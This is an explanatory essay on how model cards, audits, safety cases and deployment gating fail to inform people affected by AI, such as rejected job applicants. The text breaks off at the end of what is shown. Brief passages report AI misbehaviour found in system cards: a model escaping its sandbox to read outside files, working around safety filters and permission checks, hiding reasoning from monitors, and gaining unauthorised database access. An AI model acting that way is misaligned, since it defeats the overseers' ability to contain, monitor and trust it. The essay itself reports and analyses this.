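# How Well Model Cards, Audits, Safety Cases and Deployment Gating Inform the People AI Affects

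## What it takes to inform someone affected by an AI system

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to rank job applicants, flag welfare claims for investigation, read medical scans and drive cars. The people who build, sell and regulate these systems rely mainly on four instruments to show that a system is acceptable: published documentation, outside audits, structured arguments called safety cases, and approval before release. Supporters often say these instruments also inform the public. An affected party is a person or group whose interests can change because an AI system is used or fails, whether or not they use it themselves, such as a patient, a job applicant or a pedestrian near a driverless car. Whether the four instruments inform these people depends on what informing someone involves, and the example of a job application illustrates most of this.

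Around December 17, 2025, Erin Kistler, a product manager with a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience, applied through PayPal's website for two senior product jobs. PayPal didn't interview her or make her an offer. The web address of the application page contained the name of another company, Eightfold AI, which sells software that scores candidates from 0 to 5 on how well they match a job. In January 2026, Kistler and a second applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold. They allege in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* that the company gathered data about them from outside sources, scored them, and gave them no notice, no copy of the result and no way to dispute it. Eightfold denies the allegations, but does not dispute that its software produces the score. In *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool* (Kulp, 2026), a company spokesperson says the software uses only data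 that candidates share intentionally or customers provide. The case had moved to federal court by late April 2026, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

Before applying, Kistler needed to know that software would score her, whose software it was and what data it would draw on. PayPal was the natural party to tell her, since she was dealing with PayPal. Before the rejection, while someone could still correct a mistake, she needed to see the data and the score, which Eightfold held. Afterwards, she needed to know whether the score had counted and who could review the decision. She made a similar point in a statement that the National Law Review reprints from the New York Times: "I deserve to know what's being collected about me". She added that without feedback she could not address the issues.

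Others involved with the same software need different information. Eightfold is the developer, the company that builds the system. PayPal is the deployer, the company that uses the system on or among people. As the buyer, it will also want to compare accuracy, price and legal exposure. PayPal's recruiters are the users, who need to know what a score of 3.5 means and when to distrust it. Regulators, here the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, need evidence that the companies obey the law. Kistler chose an employer but did not choose Eightfold, and she was not a customer who could take her business elsewhere.

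An applicant who doesn't know whether AI assessed her may also be unable to pursue a claim in court. In *Mobley v. Workday*, another California case, more than 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination claim against Workday, a vendor of hiring software. Each must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday argued in November 2026 that no evidence of this exists for the overwhelming majority, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company added that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The judge will not hear Workday's arguments until March 2027. But if Workday is right on the second point, applicants cannot tell from the outcome whether software played any part, and somebody else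 has to tell them. Kistler's lawyers have the same problem. They plead "upon information and belief" that Eightfold scored her, which means that she believes it but cannot yet prove it.

### From publication to consent

Publishing information makes it available to anyone who looks for it, but doesn't send it to anyone. The lawyers behind the *Kistler* complaint worked out how Eightfold scores candidates from the company's engineering blog, privacy policy, marketing pages and a patent. A language model first compares the text of a candidate's profile with the text of the job. The software then computes features such as overlap in skills, fit of job titles and seniority, and resemblance to people who have done the job well. Another model, which Eightfold trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes, combines these features into one score. An applicant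 who has never heard of Eightfold has no reason to look for any of this information.

Notice is information that someone delivers to the affected person. The plaintiffs rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which they say covers Eightfold's scores. Where the Act applies, an employer must tell an applicant in a separate document that it will obtain a report on her, and get her written permission. Before acting on the report, it must give her a copy and a chance to dispute it. A Senate committee explained in 1969 that notice was needed because a person who does not know that a report cost him the job "has no opportunity to be confronted with the charges against him". Pauline Kim, a professor of employment law, told Kulp that even if courts apply the Act to AI scoring, it will bring only limited transparency, probably too little to ensure that the systems are fair.

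An explanation goes further than a notice by describing how the system treated a particular person. For Kistler, it would include her score, the data behind it and the features that lowered it. A notice saying only that the employer uses AI would have made her aware of the software but given her nothing to contest.

Consultation means asking affected parties for their views before a decision, with a duty to take the answers into account. Before turning the software on, PayPal could have asked job seekers whether a vendor should make inferences about their personalities. An explanation reaches applicants only after someone else has decided this.

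Consent also requires that the person be able to refuse. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that they could not opt out of the data collection without weakening their job applications. Consent is weak when refusing can lose an applicant the job. Any of these steps can include recourse, a way for affected people to act on what they learn, such as an opt-out, a correction, a human review, a complaint or an appeal.

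Medicine has the most developed practice of consent. The Belmont Report of 1979, the founding American statement on the ethics of research with human subjects, divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. By that standard, a patient who signs a form she cannot understand has not consented, even though she received the information. This model applies only partly to AI, because a patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else's, while a pedestrian cannot refuse a driverless car without taking it off the street for everybody. When people share an exposure, consultation or a decision by an accountable public body has to replace individual consent.

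### The four instruments and their readers

Developers publish model cards, which are standard documents stating a model's intended uses, test results and limits, and system cards, which do the same for a whole system. Companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable when released, use "system card" to mean the long safety report published with a new model. These documents most plainly help readers decide whether and how to use a model, but people disagree about who the readers are. Among the organisations quoted in *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a report from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, the model-hosting company Hugging Face had prospective users in mind, the Association for Computing Machinery had experts, and Mozilla had regulators. Researchers at Berkeley told the agency that long cards and audit results were important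 but "not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities".

A third-party audit is an examination of a system or company against stated criteria by a body that did not build or deploy the system. The auditor usually writes the report for the company that hired it or for a regulator, and the reader uses it to decide whether to buy the system, keep using it or accept a claim of compliance. What the auditor reports depends on the criteria, so an auditor can correctly compare selection rates for men and women and still have nothing to report about any one applicant.

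Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The developer or operator writes it, splitting one large claim into smaller ones until each rests on a test or analysis that a critic can challenge. The reader is a technical regulator or the company's own leadership, who must decide whether the system may start or keep operating.

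Deployment gating allows an AI system to be released or used only after it passes a test or gets approval, from the company itself or from a regulator. The gatekeeper may draw on model cards, audits and safety cases to make this decision, and might publish its reasons or only the result. Gating can protect people without informing them, much as drug approval protects patients who have never read a clinical trial.

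### Why the duty to inform should grow with the stakes

Affected parties need not get every step for every system. A graded duty of disclosure sets stricter requirements for what people are told, and how, as the possible effect on them grows. Canada's scale of notice for government algorithms and the risk tiers of the EU AI Act both work this way. Publication may be enough for a film recommendation, but someone given a hiring score should get notice beforehand, an explanation afterwards and some form of recourse.

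Severity and likelihood are the obvious grounds for grading, and medical law has long used them. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a US appeals court considered the case of a surgeon who had not told a young man that his back operation carried a roughly one percent risk of paralysis. The court held that a doctor must disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant, and that this depends on both how bad the harm is and how often it happens. Under that test, a doctor must disclose a one percent risk of paralysis but probably not a one percent risk of a sore back.

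People also need information earlier when a harm is harder to undo. For example, an employer can correct an applicant's wrong score before filling the job. Afterwards, the applicant may win an apology or damages, but someone else has the job.

The last ground is whether the person chose the risk. *Ethical Risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) separates three roles people can have in a risk: deciding on it, benefiting from it and being exposed to it. A mountaineer has all three. In hiring, the employer decides and benefits, the vendor earns its fee, and the applicant bears the risk of a wrong score, though she also benefits if the software picks her out of a large pool of applicants. The paper borrows the term "domination" from republican political theory for a relationship in which one party makes decisions that harm another who has no say in them. It also points out that imposing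 a risk can wrong someone without harming them, as when a reckless driver happens to hit nobody. Accuracy figures therefore cannot settle what a company owes an applicant, because even if Eightfold's scores were excellent, she would still be subject to a judgment she could not see or respond to.

Some risks may be imposed on people without their permission, since ordinary traffic would otherwise be impossible. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This seems about right for AI, and it strengthens the case for disclosure, because people who do not know they are exposed to a risk cannot judge whether the arrangement is fair to them.

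Critics of disclosure duties reply that people stop reading when notices multiply. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) gives them some support. It examined eighteen American and international disclosure policies and found the information often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. A graded rule answers part of the objection by reserving individual notices for the few systems that can do serious damage, whereas a flat rule requires the same notice for a spam filter as for a hiring score.

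This answer works less well when serious decisions are also frequent. Someone who applies for two hundred jobs would receive two hundred notices and would presumably stop reading them too. A short standard form would help, as would a second notice sent only when a score is about to count against the applicant. American states have not agreed on how much notice to require. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, Colorado has replaced its AI law with one that imposes narrower notice and disclosure duties from January 2027, and Connecticut has required covered employers since October 2026 to disclose whether AI contributed to certain mass layoffs.

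### When disclosure changes what people do

The best evidence on which disclosures get used comes from outside AI. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil study "targeted transparency", in which a government compels companies or agencies to disclose facts in a standard form for a specific purpose, such as cleaner restaurants. Fung, Weil and colleagues describe an "action cycle" in *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2004). The organisation releases new information, people notice it, understand it and change what they do, and the organisation notices the change and improves. The cycle stops if any step fails. They conclude that disclosure generally works only when its timing, place and format fit the way people already make decisions.

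In 1997, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a grade of A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue, those with a C lost it, and hygiene scores rose. Early research also found fewer hospital admissions for food-borne illness, but Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined that result in 2019 and found no reliable effect on illness. The grades are therefore stronger evidence that disclosure can change behaviour than that it can improve health.

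In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors in hospitals caused 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year, and it urged public reporting of serious errors. The state reporting schemes that Fung and colleagues reviewed had not worked. Telling an error from an unavoidable bad outcome took expert judgment, and staff often did not know that an error had occurred. Some records stayed in county courthouses. Most patients ignored the report cards they could get and asked their doctor or family instead, and many could not have chosen another hospital anyway because of where they lived or what their insurance covered.

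A job applicant is in a worse position than the diner or the patient. The action cycle depends on customers, and she is not Eightfold's customer. If she reads a disclosure and dislikes it, the vendor loses nothing unless an employer, a court or a regulator takes up her complaint. Disclosure can still help people who never read it. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, note that consumer and environmental groups can translate complicated data for everyone else, and that some chemical companies cut their toxic pollution before the public had reacted to the figures. Disclosure can also backfire. For example, hospitals that must report some measures of safety and not others may do worse on the unreported ones, or turn away the riskiest patients.

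This research supports five questions to ask of any attempt to inform an affected party:

1. Did the information reach the person? A page on Eightfold's website did not reach an applicant who was looking at PayPal's.
2. Did it concern their situation? Kistler could not work out her own score from the software's average accuracy.
3. Did it come in time? A copy of the report is worth most before the employer decides.
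4. Did it make sense to them? A letter grade does, for most diners, and a 100-point inspection sheet may not.
5. Did it leave them something to do? Affected parties can rarely take their business elsewhere, so the answer usually depends on recourse.

The fifth question also shows the limit of disclosure as a policy. Weil and colleagues think a ban on mercury in food may serve people better than a label, because shoppers would respond to the label differently and some would keep eating contaminated food. Similarly, if people cannot avoid an AI system that affects them, contest it or get anyone to change it, a safety standard or a refusal of approval may help them more than the clearest notice.

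## System cards for frontier models

The model card began as a document of one or two pages. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by researchers at Google, proposed that developers publish one with every trained model they release and include separate results for different groups of people. Until then, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), developers had mainly compared models by their overall scores on test data.

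A score over the whole set can hide a large failure. Suppose a face detector finds 950 of 1,000 test faces, or 95 percent. If 900 of the faces belong to one group and the detector finds 873 of those, it has found only 77 of the 100 faces in the other group. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, ran into this problem when commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her own face. She and other researchers went on to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, among others. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to look for these gaps before release and publish what they found. Their template has nine sections:

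1. Model details: who built the model, when, its version and type, its licence, and where to send questions or comments.
2. Intended use: the planned uses and users, and the uses that are out of scope.
3. Factors: the groups of people, instruments (such as cameras) and surroundings that may change how well the model works.
4. Metrics: the measures of performance and the cut-offs for a decision.
5. Evaluation data: the test data and the reasons for choosing it.
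6. Training data: the same details where the developer can give them, and otherwise a minimum, such as the mix of groups in the data.
7. Quantitative analyses: results for each group, and for combinations of groups.
8. Ethical considerations.
9. Caveats and recommendations.

Developers need results for combinations of groups because separate figures for each group can miss the people who belong to both. In 1976 Emma DeGraffenreid lost a lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were White and the Black factory workers were men, so a Black woman could get neither job.

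The proposal lists seven kinds of reader. Six build, adapt, buy or regulate models, or know enough about machine learning to choose between them. The seventh is "impacted individuals", who could use a card to understand a model better or to "pursue remedies". A rejected applicant who found a high error rate for people like her would have something to show a lawyer and an address to write to. But she would need to know which model had assessed her application before she could look for its card, and nothing in the template would help her learn that.

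*System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Meta, proposed "system cards", which outline a system's components, how they interact, and how the system uses data, including protected information. System cards suit lay readers better than model cards do, because people deal with a news feed or a hiring tool and never see the several models inside it. OpenAI used the same name for its safety report on GPT-4 in March 2023.

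The frontier reports differ from the 2018 card partly because frontier models can do many tasks. A smile detector has only one, so its developer can count its mistakes for each group of people. A frontier model can write software, summarise medical records or sort job applications. There is no rate at which it wrongly rejects older applicants until an employer uses it to sort applications. The developer can test for general signs of bias, but can't fill in the quantitative section of a model card for uses that other people have yet to choose.

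### A card of more than 200 pages

Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. The two names cover one model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser limits in biology and cybersecurity and is available only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic has since released version 5.2, which it announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That version has its own card, but the format is stable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards as they come out, found no meaningful change in the new card's introductory section, and the headings he works through follow much the same order (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

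The contents list of the September card runs to page 210. The space goes roughly as follows:

| Part of the card | Starts on page | Pages, about | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary and contents | 2 | 9 | Findings in brief |
| Introduction | 11 | 3 | Training data, crowd workers, usage policy, contact, outside testing |
| Catastrophic risk | 14 | 31 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, alignment risk |
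| Cyber | 45 | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Safeguards | 59 | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, bias, elections |
| Agentic safety | 77 | 13 | Misuse of the model as an agent, and attacks on it |
| Alignment | 90 | 49 | Deception, honesty, evading oversight |
| Model welfare | 139 | 27 | The model's preferences and apparent distress |
| Capabilities | 166 | 40 | Scores on coding, science, office work and health |

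The evident readers are AI safety researchers, security teams and regulators. A lay reader could manage the four-page summary, which covers all the main findings, but would need help in places. The summary mentions a "helpful-only" version of the model, meaning one without safeguards, but the term isn't explained until page 12. It also reports that monitoring found no "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Even plain words can mislead readers who don't know the earlier ratings. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" previously. The company explains that it became less certain after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

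Someone who finishes the card learns a good deal that the two-page format had no room for. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic's monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored. The company also admits that the model gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that, as an agent without production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. Customers and critics can both use these unflattering results.

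The part that Mitchell and colleagues cared about most has shrunk. The September card gives about three pages to the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about social groups. The benchmark is useful, but it doesn't measure how often the model goes wrong for a given group in a real decision.

### What a non-user would look for

Much of the Anthropic card, including the pages on weapons, cyberattacks and influence campaigns, concerns harm that users might do to people who have never used Claude. For example, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Readers can therefore learn something about the dangers the public is exposed to.

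The card is much less useful to people whose employer, insurer or clinic uses the model to make decisions about them. None of the headings in its table of contents concerns these people. The healthcare section is listed under capabilities and reports benchmark scores. For the requirements on high-risk uses, the introduction refers readers to Anthropic's usage policy, so a patient who wanted to know what a clinic must do would first have to find out that the clinic used Claude, then open a second document.

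The introduction gives one contact point, the company's support page. The contents list has no heading for complaints, corrections or appeals. Among non-users, people who run websites can keep Anthropic's data-gathering program off their pages with a standard file, robots.txt, which the company has committed to respecting, but people whose details appear on someone else's website have no equivalent option.

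The system card's contents list has a heading for consulting the model but none for consulting the people it affects. In the section on model welfare, Anthropic says it consulted versions of Mythos 5.1 during training and reports which changes the model would most like. The model most often chose informational ones, such as being told about harmful mistakes and being consulted about versions of itself without safeguards. These are reasonable things to want, whatever the moral status of AI, and they are close to what a job applicant or a patient would get from notice and consultation.

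Some facts that matter to non-users are on pages meant for customers. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, using the model requires Anthropic to keep data for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring. If an office worker pastes a client's letter into Fable, the letter is presumably kept too, but the client has no reason to read the product page.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) is easier to start reading because it opens with a seven-point safety overview, which the company also issued separately as *Safety Overview*. The first point states that Astra has reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to use them to attack a range of well-defended systems without human direction. Other points are harder to understand ("a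 Pareto improvement in safely completing unsafe requests"). The card also describes protections for teenagers, including tools for parents, who may not use ChatGPT themselves.

OpenAI keeps a change log at the top of the card. By the end of September it had corrected health benchmark scores from a misconfigured test, removed a chart it thought confusing, and added appendices on further models and a new agent product. Keeping the log is good practice, but anyone who read the card at launch saw some wrong scores.

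OpenAI warns more than once that its safety scores are not estimates of how its models behave in ordinary use. It builds many of the tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates are higher than in normal traffic. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a parent cannot learn from the scores how often the model mishandles a conversation about self-harm.

### What developers leave blank

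Most developers write far less than Anthropic or OpenAI. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90 percent covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needed. About 65 percent mentioned safety evaluation, about 60 percent mentioned bias, and a similar share mentioned out-of-scope uses, but the entries on safety and bias were often superficial. Only about 20 percent covered interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside the model. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings, which makes it hard for readers to find.

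The same team scored the documentation of 50 models automatically. A program searched the web for each item, and three language models voted on whether the coverage was detailed, superficial or absent. Leading companies such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 percent, while most providers scored below 60. The largest gap was in deceptive behaviour, where the models lost 148 of a possible 200 points in total. They lost 116 points on child safety tests. The scores depend on what the search found and the language models recognised, so they measure how complete the documentation is, but a high score is little evidence of accuracy. The list of scored items includes energy use and the number of tokens a model accepts, but not a contact address, which Mitchell and colleagues had put in the first section of their template.

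Other studies show the same imbalance. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) checked Hugging Face models against the fields of an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of what went into a model. Almost every model had the basic identifying fields, and the largest gaps were in the fields that belong to a model card. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) found that model cards across several domains covered technical details well, evaluation and usage less well, and governance poorly. Incident reporting was among the missing items, although someone harmed by a model would want the incident record more than details of the architecture.

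*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers, rather than single documents, on 100 indicators, each with a definition and an example of adequate disclosure. The indicators cover the data and computing power that go into a model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. The researchers asked each company for a report, gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, and let companies respond to their scores. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

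The fall in the average score from 58 exaggerates the decline in transparency. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that for the December 2025 edition the team changed the indicators for the first time, adding new topics and tightening the requirements on several old ones. The list of companies also changed. Four newcomers scored low (DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, xAI and Midjourney 14 each), and without them the average would have been about 49. Still, part of the decline was real. Only 30 percent of the companies the team approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent a year earlier. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

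The important result for affected parties is that the companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use the models after release, and the effects of that use. Companies published many tests of what their models can do and what might go wrong, but little about what had happened to anyone. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to fix many of these gaps, and they suggest that policymakers consider stepping in.

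The market seems to reward some kinds of openness. The three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A plausible reason is that a bank buying a model can demand documentation and go elsewhere if it doesn't get it, though the bank's loan applicants can't do the same.

### What California makes companies publish

California has turned part of this voluntary practice into law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. As passed, it covers developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it puts its heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its main disclosures go to two different audiences:

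| Disclosure | When | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk (large developers) | Yearly review; changes within 30 days | Anyone, on the company's website |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | Before or at release | Anyone, on the company's website |
| Summary of risks from the company's internal use of its models (large developers) | Normally every three months | California's Office of Emergency Services |
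| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |

The transparency report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, and a way for a person to communicate with the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A company may put all this in a system card. These requirements probably explain some of the routine details in the introduction to Anthropic's card, where the company states that Claude is multilingual and outputs only text, and names the California law shortly before linking to its support page. The card's only contact point may therefore be there because of the law, which does not require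 anyone to reply.

SB 53 also uses a narrow definition of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of damage. A model that wrongly rejected thousands of job applicants would fall outside this definition.

Incident reports go to the state and are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year. Members of the public have some recourse because they can report a critical safety incident to the office themselves, but people outside the company will often be the last to learn that an AI system was involved. There are decent reasons to keep the reports confidential. A detailed account of how a model broke into a database could help the next attacker, and companies may report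 more frankly if they don't expect their reports to become public. The state could still require a company to tell the people whose data the model reached, but SB 53 itself contains no such duty.

Incidents in the law's first year show why governments want incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that since the law passed, models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They describe the law as a way to produce evidence for future policy, with companies designing their own safety practices and disclosing the evidence, and government bodies checking it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

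Basic questions about the law are still open, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues also think California needs a stronger body of evaluators and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They support the approach, and one of them has since joined Anthropic, so their list of unfinished work is unlikely to be too harsh. They intend the evidence for policymakers, and California residents benefit indirectly if the state uses it well.

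### Reading on the public's behalf

Developers can defend long technical cards on similar grounds. Hardly anyone outside the field would read even a good two-page card, and simplifying the report would deprive experts of the details they need to find mistakes. If journalists, researchers and regulators read the cards carefully and pass on what matters, the public can be well informed without reading them. Weil and colleagues found that consumer and environmental groups did this with pollution data.

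News coverage clearly does pass some of a system card's findings on to the public. The day after OpenAI published the Astra card, Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, told readers of the technology site eWeek that the new model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* brought the news to people who mostly read about phones, and its opening line calls the model "capable of hiding its reasoning from internal monitors". OpenAI's finding was narrower, since it rested largely on tests in which researchers had told the model to evade the monitors. The simplified version still gives lay readers a roughly correct idea of the problem, and far more than they would have got from the card alone.

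Specialists also challenge Anthropic's conclusions. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examines how the company decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its second threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers urge Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, expand its trials with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. Mowshowitz accepted the same decision for version 5.2, but objected to the decision that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

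This defence holds only if these readers have enough time. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong forum review of an earlier Anthropic card, says that with 319 pages "you have to say 'okay sure' and skip over various things". The reviewer is a specialist who routinely reads such cards. Anthropic published cards on September 1, September 22 and November 9, and OpenAI revised its own three times in September. AI tools may do more of the reading, but someone will still have to decide what matters to the public.

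Readers also need to be able to check and compare the results. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their tests, so critics can usually challenge the reasoning but have to take the numbers on trust. OpenAI cautions that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones unless it repeats them in the new table. System cards also lack a common measure like the pounds of toxic chemicals that the law made every plant report, which allowed environmental groups to shame chemical companies.

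Someone also has to be able to act on what a system card discloses. Mowshowitz published his objection two days after Fable 5.2 went on sale. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but a company that discloses a worrying result and releases the model anyway may have fully complied with the law.

These conditions are at least partly met for the largest dangers. Everyone is exposed to the risk of a biological weapon and nobody can opt out individually, so a few dozen capable readers with access to officials and the press may do more good than millions of notices. The defence is much weaker for the job applicant or the patient, because an expert can pass on only what the card contains. A reporter who read the whole Anthropic card could not tell an applicant whether an employer had used Fable to sort her CV. Only the employer or its software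 supplier could. But developers could publish how much of their business comes from hiring, lending or health care, what they require of customers in those fields, and how many complaints they receive from people who are not customers.

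## What readers outside the companies get from AI documentation

In one survey, only 29 percent of people who use generative AI in their work knew of system cards, and 32 percent knew of model cards. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026 what they want to know about AI tools and whether they can find it. The respondents were 250 end-users, 94 builders (developers and product staff) and 56 policymakers (people who work on AI rules or advise on them).

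| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say current practices reflect their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Know of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Average gap between importance and availability | 35 points | 17 points | 22 points |
| Gap for statements of confidence | 55 points | 29 points | 30 points |

The gaps in the table come from questions about 13 features. Six are things people may see while using a tool, such as source citations, plain-language explanations and a statement of how confident the system is in its answer. The other seven concern the company and its rules, such as privacy policies, independent audits, public documentation and ways to seek a remedy. Participants rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5, then said whether the AI tool they had used most recently, or one they used regularly,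 offered it. Each gap is the average importance rating, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, minus the percentage of participants who said yes, excluding those who were unsure. For end-users, importance averaged 82 and availability 47, which gives the gap of 35.

End-users' widest gap was for statements of confidence. Information about training data and system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) had some of the widest gaps in all three groups. The end-users' gap for public documentation was 38 points.

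The exact size of a gap means little, because the calculation subtracts a share of people from a rating of importance. Comparing the groups is more useful. All three rated the features about equally important, so their gaps differ almost entirely because of what they thought was available. Some of this difference is probably because some groups know better where to look. For example, 80 percent of builders said their tool provided privacy information, compared with 66 percent of end-users, although companies publish their privacy policies for everyone.

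Leaving out the unsure answers also hides how many people don't know what their tool has. If 40 people say a tool has independent audits, 60 say it doesn't and 50 are unsure, the method puts availability at 40 percent, though only 27 percent of the whole group knew of any. In the survey, 121 people were unsure whether their tool had independent audits and 97 were unsure whether it had public documentation, compared with between 10 and 35 for the features that appear on screen.

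But the difference between end-users and the other groups may be smaller than it appears. Most end-users came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, while the researchers found most policymakers through their own contacts. People who know researchers in this field are probably more likely than their colleagues to have heard of model cards. It is unclear how the researchers found most of the builders, because the paper's main text and appendix differ. All the participants spoke English, and about two-thirds lived in the United States or South Africa.

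It is also unclear how many end-users had ever opened a model card. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a Google-funded guide for managers, uses the same survey but describes the 32 percent as people who had accessed one. On either reading, about two-thirds of these end-users had never opened a card.

### Users and people whom others assess

People reading an AI tool's answer seem to have little use for documentation. Smith and colleagues asked end-users to imagine asking a chatbot about a four-hour headache, and to choose the three kinds of further information they would find most useful. Sources came first, at 74 percent, followed by an explanation, at 66 percent. A statement of what the tool should and shouldn't be used for got 44 percent, compared with 12 percent when the question was where the magnetic north pole is. Only 6 percent chose a public document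 about how the system was built, and 4 percent chose an independent audit.

Builders instead had to pick a model for a product. The share who chose at least one item about the company or its rules, such as documentation or an audit, was 77 percent, compared with 56 percent in the north pole example. This fits the earlier evidence that model cards mainly help people decide whether to use a model.

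None of the survey's scenarios involved a person being assessed by someone else's AI system. The survey counted participants as end-users only if they used generative AI in their main role, so it covers people who knew they were using AI, whether by choice or because their job required it. Their answers can mislead if read as the views of affected people in general. Only 13 to 15 percent of end-users and builders made knowing that something was AI-generated a priority, compared with a third of policymakers. Someone who opens a chatbot already knows that it is AI, whereas Kistler, the job applicant in the Eightfold case, needed to know that AI was involved before she could ask anything else.

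The researchers also held a focus group over Zoom with 20 end-users, who had questions beyond the answers on the screen, such as where their data went, who kept it and what for. One asked of the companies, "Who is going to hold them responsible?", and several thought current regulation was too weak to do so. One of the three stories they discussed concerned a non-user. A woman called Aisha sees a post with an AI-generated picture of enormous snowdrifts in her parents' city, but the post doesn't say the picture is AI-generated. She can't reach her parents by phone and is about to drive there when they call to say they are fine. The published results don't separate her case from those of the two chatbot users, so the study cannot show whether people in her position want different information.

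### What lawyers and campaigners objected to

Researchers have also consulted people whose job is to protect those whom AI affects. Between July and October 2023, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024), interviewed 19 of them, 13 from civil society organisations and six from law and regulation. Each described what an ideal document would tell them, then read a real one aloud with comments and discussed how companies could be made more accountable. The choice included Google's model cards, Meta's system cards and Microsoft's Transparency Notes, which explain how a product works and what its limits are. The study uses "end-users" for anyone an AI system may affect, including people who never touch it. The researchers grouped the objections into four barriers:

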